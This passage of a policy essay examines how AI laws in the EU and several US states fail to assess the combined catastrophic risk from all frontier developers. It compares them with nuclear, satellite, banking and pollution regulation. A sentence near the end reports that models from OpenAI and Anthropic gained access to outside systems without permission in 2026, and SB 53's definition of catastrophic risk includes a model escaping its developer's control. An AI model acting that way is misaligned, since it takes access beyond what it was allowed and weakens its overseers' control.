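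The panel could probably give the same warning as ordinary advice. It has a general duty to advise and support the AI Office, "in particular" on a list of tasks (activeMind.legal, *Article 68*), so the list doesn't seem exhaustive. The EU therefore has experts who could assess the whole sector and an office with much of the information they would need, but none of these provisions requires such an assessment.

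### California's test of contribution

California adopted *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

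A chatbot can contribute to an attack that would have happened without it, so it can contribute even if its marginal risk is zero. Under Meta's framework, in contrast, a model counts as critical only if the catastrophe would not have occurred without it. SB 53 doesn't define what it means to "materially" contribute, so a developer could argue that help available from any chatbot is immaterial.

Another part of the definition makes that argument difficult. The act excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a web page counts as an existing source but a rival's chatbot does not. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, except that it changes as people publish new web pages. Some people also post chatbots' answers online, and the act doesn't settle whether a page copied from a chatbot counts as a source other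 than a model. However, the exclusion covers only information. A chatbot that helps someone correct a failed experiment is probably offering more than substantially similar information, even if every fact it uses is in a textbook.

California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own thresholds. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

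The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Given how the act defines catastrophic risk, a company might violate this rule if it called its risk low only because its rivals were equally dangerous. But the act exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

The legislature seems to have understood that risks combine, because it wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it didn't require anyone to calculate a collective risk. Under the act, as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the Office must pool information from all developers in an annual report, starting in January 2027. That report covers critical safety incidents, most of which involve deaths or injuries that have already happened, but it doesn't have to cover the risk assessments.

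### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so California's law is the only one of the three fully in force at the end of 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as similar to California's law in that both have developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that developers must report serious incidents to the state. Neither article mentions a duty to assess developers together.

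Illinois goes further on verification. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that developers send the results to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

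The audits address one of the main criticisms of California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But if auditors approved all five developers in an industry, they would have established only that each company had met its own obligations, and the combined risk could still be high.

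This could become more important as the number of models grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If each model independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.5% with five models, 3.0% with 30 and 18.1% with 200. The real increase would probably be smaller, since many new models will replace old ones and models from the same company share flaws. Still, limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk unless something also limits the number of models.

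A federal law modelled on SB 53 would also leave no agency responsible for estimating the total risk from all developers, even if Congress added audits. Anthropic's June proposal also calls for a separate framework and risk reports from each developer. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least as strict, but this wouldn't make any federal agency responsible for estimating the total risk.

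### Five compliant assessments

If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident over the next ten years, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. If each developer considers its own risk acceptable, explains why, and files every document the law requires, would any authority notice the combined risk?

California's Office of Emergency Services would receive five sets of summaries about internal use. It could compare them, but SB 53 requires it to restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know, and it has no duty to add up the risks. From 2028, Illinois would receive five audit reports showing that each company had complied. The AI Office in Brussels would be in the best position to notice the combined risk, because it would have five nearly complete reports on the models and their safeguards. An official there might well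 compare them, but the Code would not require this.

Even an official who tried to add up the companies' risks would struggle. Samwald and colleagues allow companies to express a risk as a qualitative score such as "moderate", and such scores can't be added together. The reports might also cover different periods or disasters of different sizes. Adding the risks would overstate the total if the companies had flaws in common or if attackers could switch between their chatbots.

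A single developer cannot easily find out how much its risks overlap with its rivals'. Someone with all five reports could look for common causes, such as a model that several companies use to write code. Finding one might be more useful than knowing the total, since it would identify something to fix.

Suppose the official did all this and decided that the total risk should be no more than 1%. If the accidents were independent, each of the five companies would have to reduce its risk to about 0.2%, or to about 0.1% if there were ten companies. The right limit for one company depends on how many others there are, which the company can't control. The AI Office could challenge a company's justification for its limit, but it would be hard to argue that any of the five had broken a rule.

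### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a way to give developers a financial interest in the sector's total risk. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. ("Residual" here means the unpaid damages, not the risk left after safeguards.) He bases the idea on state guaranty associations, which cover claims when an insurer becomes insolvent. Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which the authorities might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

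Friedman argues that no developer could pay for the worst disasters. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay, and victims would go without compensation. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends more on safety may fall behind.

The effect on incentives could be large. Return to the careful developer with a 1% risk and its four careless rivals with 10% each. Suppose a catastrophe costs $300 billion and each company can pay $100 billion. Without the scheme, the careful developer expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. With the scheme, if the other four companies split the remaining $200 billion equally, it also expects to pay for its rivals' disasters:

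4 × 10% × $50 billion = $20 billion

Ignoring the possibility of two disasters at once, getting one rival to cut its risk from 10% to 1% would save the careful developer $4.5 billion, while eliminating its own risk would save only $1 billion. Because the developer would be paying for its rivals' recklessness, it could no longer use that recklessness as an excuse.

If the shares matched the companies' true risks, the careful developer would pay 1/31 of each rival's unpaid bill, and its expected cost would fall to $2.6 billion. But Friedman's suggested measures mainly track size. Two companies with the same computing power, models and revenue would pay the same even if only one had good safeguards. The authorities don't have the reliable way to measure safeguards that they would need to charge the careful company less.

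A company might also take more risks if others will pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money. He recognises that bankruptcy could do harm, for instance if less scrupulous developers then acquired the company's staff and assets. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, and suggests treating the other companies' payments as loans. He also argues that companies that expect their rivals to become reckless will have more reason to monitor them.

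As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme works only if courts find somebody liable. A developer whose chatbot helped a terrorist could use the marginal argument as a legal defence, claiming that the terrorist would otherwise have used another chatbot. Developers may also not have enough money to pay the damages. Five companies with $100 billion each could cover about 3% of the pandemic's estimated cost. Courts might be unable to collect anything from foreign developers. The prospect of damages also can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

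Friedman expects companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and audits. They might also set up a joint insurer that gives more cover to members with more safeguards. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, but he thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests adding an explicit exemption to the statute to remove doubt.

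Sharing a tool that detects dangerous goals in models would probably be easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend, because courts are usually strict when competitors agree to restrict what they sell. A joint insurer could also set standards that its founders meet but newcomers can't afford to. The exemption would work best in a federal law, because a state can generally shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only if it clearly authorises and actively supervises them.

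### Common minimum safeguards

A legal minimum would reduce the risk directly, before a disaster happens. The heads of OpenAI called for shared standards in November, and the EU's Code already contains one for security. The Code requires companies, when protecting against theft, to take account of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies may use alternatives to the Code's listed measures if they achieve the same objectives.

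Minimum standards help most against misuse, but only if they apply to every developer. A single developer outside the rules can remove most of the benefit, as in the earlier switching examples. The EU's Code is voluntary, and the American state laws impose their main duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need further laws.

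The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes most foreign companies. But enforcing a minimum standard against a company with no American staff or assets would be difficult, and if the company had already released its model's weights, a fine would not undo the release.

A minimum standard helps more reliably with independent accidents, because each developer that complies lowers the total risk whatever the others do. But the total will still grow if more developers enter the market. The standard could also quickly become outdated. Friedman's example is a rule that covers only models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models once they became just as dangerous.

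Companies might also treat the legal minimum as all they need to do, though negligence law provides some protection against this. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse a missing safeguard merely by showing that its competitors had none either.

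Antitrust is less of a problem if a legislature sets the minimum standard, because the companies are then following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. It is more of a problem if the companies write the standard, because smaller rivals could complain that the leaders chose requirements only they could afford.

### Pooled reporting

Pooled reporting would add the least work for developers, because they already write most of the necessary documents. California could extend its annual report on incidents to cover risk assessments. The AI Office could probably ask its scientific panel for a yearly estimate without a new law. To make the results comparable, developers would have to use the same categories of harm and the same time period, and disclose which models, tools and data they share.

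One drawback is that an agency holding detailed accounts of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Anonymity would also be hard to protect in such a small industry. If only two companies contributed to a published total, each could calculate the other's figure by subtracting its own. Developers might understate their risks if they expected a high total to lead to stricter rules, and the agency would struggle to detect this without independent checks. Even honest estimates are unreliable, so the agency would do better to publish a range than a single percentage, and to include any shared flaws it had found.

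The antitrust objection is weakest for this proposal. Reporting confidential information to a government is much safer than exchanging it with competitors, as long as the published version doesn't reveal companies' plans to each other.

But an agency that can only publish the total risk can't reduce it. If it announced that the five developers in the example posed a combined risk of 4.9%, each could accept the figure and blame the other four. The agency or another authority would also need the power to lower every developer's limit when the total was too high.

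| Law or proposal | Whose risk counts | Baseline | Whether competitors' conduct counts | Who must add up the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Each provider's models | Mostly unspecified; downloadable models for the security exemption | As background information and for the security exemption | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Each developer's models | For information, whatever is public from sources other than AI models | Rivals' chatbots don't count as existing sources | Nobody; the state pools only incidents |
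| New York, RAISE Act | Each developer's models | None that the law firms mention | Not in the duties they describe | Nobody, on their accounts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Each developer's models, with audits of compliance | None that the law firms mention | Not in the duties they describe | Nobody, on their accounts |
| Shared liability | All developers, through payments after a disaster | None needed | Yes, because each company pays for the others | Nobody, though each company has a reason to |
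| Common minimum safeguards | Each developer | A fixed standard of protection | No | Nobody |
| Pooled reporting | All developers together | One common baseline | Yes | A public body |

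## How other industries' rules treat combined risk

No AI law yet requires an authority to add up the risks from all developers. Regulators of reactors, satellites, banks and pollution found the same gap in their own rules earlier, when limits that looked safe for each unit turned out to allow a worrying total risk. Their responses vary widely, and even the regulators with excellent data have mostly not limited the total.

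### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for each reactor to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. If all of the world's roughly 440 power reactors were exactly at that level, there would be on average 440 × 0.0001 = 0.044 such accidents per year, or about one every 23 years. The chance of at least one in any given decade would be about 36%.

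The NRC regulates only the roughly 95 American reactors, which together would have an accident about once a century if each just met the NRC's objective. Many reactors are probably safer than that (Japanese utilities report estimates of roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000). Still, the objective stays the same however many reactors a country builds, so nobody can use it to argue that there are too many.

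The objective also has limited force. NRC policy is to use its safety goals generically, "not to make specific licensing decisions". In 1996 the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended making the core damage objective a fundamental goal and deriving guidelines for individual plants from the goals. George Apostolakis, a committee member, recalled at an NRC meeting in 2000 that the commissioners had refused to make the objective a fundamental goal. According to an NRC document on the proposal (2000), the agency's mission is to protect public health and the environment, and it regards reactor safety in itself as the operator's responsibility.

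The fundamental goals concern health and work like limits on marginal risk. A plant may add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than a thousandth to their existing risk of dying of cancer. NRC staff (1998) describe the second goal as addressing risk to society. But its numerical limit is an average for the people near the plant, so it is the same whether a thousand or a million people live there.

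The NRC is stricter about how risk builds up at a single reactor. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers operators who want to make changes that add a little risk. For an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, the operator normally has to show that the reactor's total is still below 1 in 10,000, and has to keep track of the changes together. This pairs a limit on each step with a fixed limit on the total. In the earlier example of ten model releases, that pairing would have stopped the developers at the third. (A 2025 executive order told the NRC to rewrite its rules and guidance, so the details may change.)

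The Fukushima accident in March 2011 exposed a different weakness. One earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors on the same site. If three reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year and their accidents are independent, the chance that all three are damaged in the same year is one in a trillion. Analysts who studied each reactor separately could therefore easily dismiss the possibility of damage to all three.

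The NRC has since carried out a risk study of an entire site, including its reactors and its stores of spent fuel. The analysts first list the reactors' shared dependencies, such as power supplies or exposure to the same earthquake. They then estimate how likely trouble at one reactor is to spread to another through each one, and recalculate the chance of core damage. Suppose two reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, and damage to one brings a 10% chance of damage to the other. The chance that both are damaged in a year is then 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than if they were independent. The NRC lists better methods for assessing accidents that involve several reactors as a possible use of the study. But the 1 in 10,000 objective still applies to one reactor at a time.

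Congress gave nuclear plant operators a financial interest in each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Since 1975, much of that cover has come from the operators. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, the owner of every American power reactor has to contribute. This is close to the shared liability that Friedman proposes for AI developers. It has worked as a legal arrangement for half a century, though no American accident has been large enough to trigger the payments.

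It was possible to estimate the combined risk because reactors are large, licensed and easy to count, and engineers agree on what core damage is. Operators also maintain detailed models of how their plants could fail, and the NRC can demand information. But none of this helps if people don't want to know the answer. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima.

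### Satellites

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American satellites because they use radio frequencies. It expects each satellite in low orbit to have less than a 0.001 chance of colliding with a large object during its time in space. A constellation of 10,000 satellites that only just meet this limit would be expected to have ten collisions. If each satellite lasts five years and its operator replaces them throughout a 20-year licence, the operator will launch 40,000 satellites, and the expected number of collisions will be 40.

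The real number should be much lower. Under the FCC's method, an operator can normally count the risk as zero while a satellite can steer out of the way, so the risk comes mostly from satellites that have failed. But multiplying the limit by the number of satellites ignores that each collision can scatter thousands of fragments, making later collisions more likely.

The FCC (2020) asked for comment on the collision risk of systems with many satellites, and companies split according to their commercial interests. According to SpaceNews, Eutelsat, SES and Viasat wanted some limit on the aggregate risk, while SpaceX, Amazon and Telesat, which were building or planning large constellations, opposed one. According to Communications Daily (2024), Eutelsat's OneWeb objected that judging satellites individually ignores how many there are. The National Space Society replied that an aggregate limit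 would hold identical satellites to different standards depending on who operated them.

Amazon added that one constellation is probably safer than the same number of satellites divided among several companies. This is plausible because a single operator knows where all its own satellites are going. The point also supports a limit that covers all operators together. If each constellation were allowed one expected collision, ten constellations could together have ten, and a company might get around the limit by splitting its fleet in two.

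The FCC once imposed an aggregate condition on a single company. In 2022 it allowed SpaceX to launch up to a quarter of its 30,000 proposed second-generation Starlink satellites, but SpaceX would have to stop launching if its failed satellites spent a total of more than 100 years in orbit (the "100 object years" rule). Twenty failed satellites that each took five years to fall would reach the limit. Failed satellites can be observed, so this rule is much easier to enforce than a limit on an estimated probability.

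But the FCC has not made such limits a general rule. Its July order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), replaced its satellite rules but kept the same limits on collision probability. The FCC presumes that a system meeting those limits is in the public interest, and it no longer has to approve a company's debris plan before granting a licence. NASA had suggested a standard for how large constellations should bring their satellites down. The FCC declined to adopt it because neither agency had defined "large constellation", though it is asking for further comment on debris. The FCC's chairman wants companies to be able to operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites". The current limit would allow 200 expected collisions for 200,000 satellites.

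The new rules require operators to share real-time tracking information, which should help everyone estimate the total risk and avoid individual collisions. But Scripps News' *Collisions in space are a growing concern* reports that the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee told the FCC that federal law gives it no clear authority over space safety. So although anyone can count the objects in low orbit (there are over 18,000 satellites, more than twice as many as six years ago), it is still unsettled who may limit them.

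### Banking

Suppose five banks each own $100 billion of assets and owe $95 billion, so each can lose $5 billion before it is insolvent. Each has $40 billion in the same mortgage bonds. A regulator who examined the banks one at a time would find them equally sound. Then one bank fails because of fraud, and its creditors sell its bonds quickly, pushing the price down 15%. The other four banks lose $6 billion each and become insolvent too.

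Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2007–09. Losses spread from investment vehicles that banks had kept off their books to the banks themselves and then to investment banks, as the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier describe. Their paper *CoVaR* (2008) proposes a way to measure how closely one institution's trouble coincides with everyone else's.

They start from value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm will exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. CoVaR is the same figure for the whole financial system, calculated on the assumption that a particular bank is in a given condition. A bank's contribution is the difference between two conditions:

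ΔCoVaR = the system's VaR when the bank is in distress − the system's VaR when the bank is in its median state

Suppose the financial system has a 1% chance of losing more than $200 billion when a bank is doing as well as usual, and a 1% chance of losing more than $260 billion when that bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $60 billion. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a bank's size, its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its own funds) and its reliance on short-term borrowing to make long-term loans all help to predict its ΔCoVaR. In a later version of their paper, they calculated that a forecast made from data for the end of 2006 would have predicted more than half of the covariances seen during the financial crisis.

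ΔCoVaR compares a bank in trouble with the same bank in normal times, rather than with a world without the bank, as marginal risk would. It also doesn't show causation, since a bank may have a high figure just by being exposed to the same shocks as its rivals.

The same comparison could be informative for AI. In the earlier example, five developers share a 0.5% chance of a flaw that ruins all their models, and each also has a 0.5% chance of a separate accident. If one developer has no catastrophe, there is a 2.0% chance that at least one of the others does. If it has one, the chance is 51%, because its failure may well come from the shared flaw. A regulator who looked only at that developer's marginal risk, about 0.5%, would miss how much more likely the others are to have a catastrophe when one developer does.

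Banking regulators don't set capital requirements from CoVaR, but they do charge for contributions to the total. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before creditors suffer. Under the international Basel rules, the most important banks must hold extra capital worth between 1% and 3.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. The US Federal Reserve explains its own surcharge with a simple rule:

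Probability that the bank fails × damage if it fails = the same for every large bank

A bank whose failure would do five times as much damage as another's should be a fifth as likely to fail, and it needs enough extra capital to achieve that. If the same rule applied to AI, the developer with the most capable model would have to meet the strictest limit.

The surcharges also have a baseline problem, because the Basel method uses something much like a moving baseline. It scores a bank largely by its share of the total for all large banks, on measures such as size and connections to other banks. If all the banks double in size, their shares and surcharges stay the same, although the system has become more dangerous. Under its 2015 rule, the Federal Reserve also calculates a score that uses fixed reference amounts and so rises when all the banks grow. It then applies whichever surcharge is higher.

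Regulators can estimate banks' combined risk because losses are measured in money, which can be added up, and because listed banks have share prices that change every day. They can also inspect the banks' books and test them all against the same hypothetical recession. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. AI developers have no equivalent history of smaller losses from which to estimate how their failures are correlated.

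### Environmental law

In environmental law, a cumulative-effects assessment considers a project's effects together with those of other projects. The European Union's rules on environmental impact assessment require developers to describe how their project's effects combine with those of existing and approved projects. Authorities must also consider these combined effects when they decide whether a small project needs an assessment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting projects below a certain size without ensuring that developers couldn't avoid assessment by splitting a large project into small ones. An AI company that reached a dangerous capability through five small releases would raise the same problem.

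The EU is stricter about protected natural sites. Under the Habitats Directive, authorities must assess any project likely to harm such a site significantly, "either individually or in combination" with others. They may normally approve it only if they are certain that it won't damage the site. In the Netherlands, many sites already receive more nitrogen than their plants can tolerate, mostly from farming. The government had allowed small additional emissions because it expected other measures to reduce the total later. The country's highest administrative court struck down this scheme in 2019, and thousands of construction and farming projects stalled. So a rule that counts everybody's contributions can stop projects, but it may most affect newcomers whose own contribution is tiny.

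The United States has moved in the other direction. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 told agencies to include cumulative effects, which they defined as a project's impact added to that of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible. Those actions could be "individually minor but collectively significant". The Trump administration withdrew the regulations in 2025, which left each agency to write its own procedures.

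In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the duty further. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to study the effects of extra drilling at one end or refining at the other, since those were separate projects over which it had no authority. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on which effects to study. An agency may still study cumulative effects, but it has become much harder to force one to do so. SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reports a vote to remove satellite licensing from the process altogether.

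NEPA only ever required agencies to study the total, whereas the Clean Water Act of 1972 can limit it. If a river is too polluted, the state must work out the largest amount of each pollutant that the river can take and divide it up:

Total allowed = the sum of the limits for factories and sewage plants + an allowance for farms and other diffuse sources + a margin of safety

The limit for each source of pollution comes from a limit for the whole river, so if another factory opens, it has to pollute almost nothing or somebody else has to pollute less. The other cases lack this step. It is possible here because scientists can measure what is in the water and because phosphorus from different pipes can be added together. The weak point is farm runoff, which the federal permit system mostly leaves out.

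### Small contributions in court

Courts have often had to decide whether someone can escape responsibility because others are doing the same thing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that regulation would hardly matter, partly because growing emissions from China and India would probably outweigh any reduction. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a small reduction would still slow the growth in global emissions, whatever happened elsewhere, and that governments usually deal with large problems one step at a time. In 2009 the agency found that these gases endanger the public, and it began to regulate them. It repealed that finding in February 2026.

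In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 ordered the government to cut national emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that the Netherlands produces a very small share of the world's emissions. The court held that each country is responsible for its own part and that no reduction is negligible, because the world can emit only so much before warming becomes dangerous. The government had also argued that other countries would emit more if the Netherlands emitted less, but the appeal court rejected this claim as unsubstantiated.

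Both rulings rely on the fact that every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the harm. They would be good precedents for judging a developer whose models might cause an independent accident, since its contribution also adds to the total. They fit chatbot misuse less well if attackers can switch companies, but the appeal court's answer to the Dutch government could still be applied: a developer that argues attackers would switch would have to prove it.

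In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell attributed her tumours to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

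If five unfiltered chatbots have equal market shares and nobody can tell which one a terrorist used, the *Sindell* rule would make each company pay a fifth of the damages, which matches the Shapley values in the earlier example. But the rule suits DES better than chatbots, because the pills were identical and a company's sales were therefore a good guide to the harm it caused. Chatbots differ in capability and protection, so a careful company with many customers would pay far too much. Companies may also keep logs that show which chatbot the terrorist used. The court then wouldn't need the rule, and would instead face the problem in Williams and colleagues' asbestos analogy.

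### What frontier AI has and what it lacks

| Case | What made an estimate of the total possible | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Licensed reactors, an agreed definition of core damage, operators' own risk models | Nothing, beyond each reactor's own limits |
| Satellites | Objects that radar can track, shared location data | Nothing general; one condition on Starlink |
| Banking | Losses in money, daily prices, access to the banks' books | Nothing directly; surcharges make the most important banks safer |
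| River pollution | Measurable pollutants that add up | A limit for the river, divided among the sources |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few operators, so a regulator could easily list the companies. It is less obvious what else to count. A reactor runs in one place for a known number of years, but a model may run in thousands of copies, and anyone can copy an open-weight model without telling the developer.

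AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage. Nuclear engineers chose an event that comes before a disaster and is much more common, so they can learn from near misses. An AI regulator could similarly count how often each company's models gain access to outside systems without permission, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The regulator would learn little about weapons from this count, but it would at least measure the same thing at each company.

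Shared data is the condition AI most clearly lacks. The EU's AI Office receives detailed reports, but nobody has anything like the share prices and common stress tests that banking regulators use to see which firms would fail together. A common test for AI would be fairly simple to design. An authority could try the same new jailbreak on every company's chatbot on the same day and record how many it worked on.

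Much as with satellites, several authorities have power over individual AI developers, but none has a clear duty to control their combined risk. Even a clear duty may not be enough. In 1972, Congress told states to calculate pollution limits for their rivers, but most did very little until environmental groups sued the government in the 1980s and 1990s.
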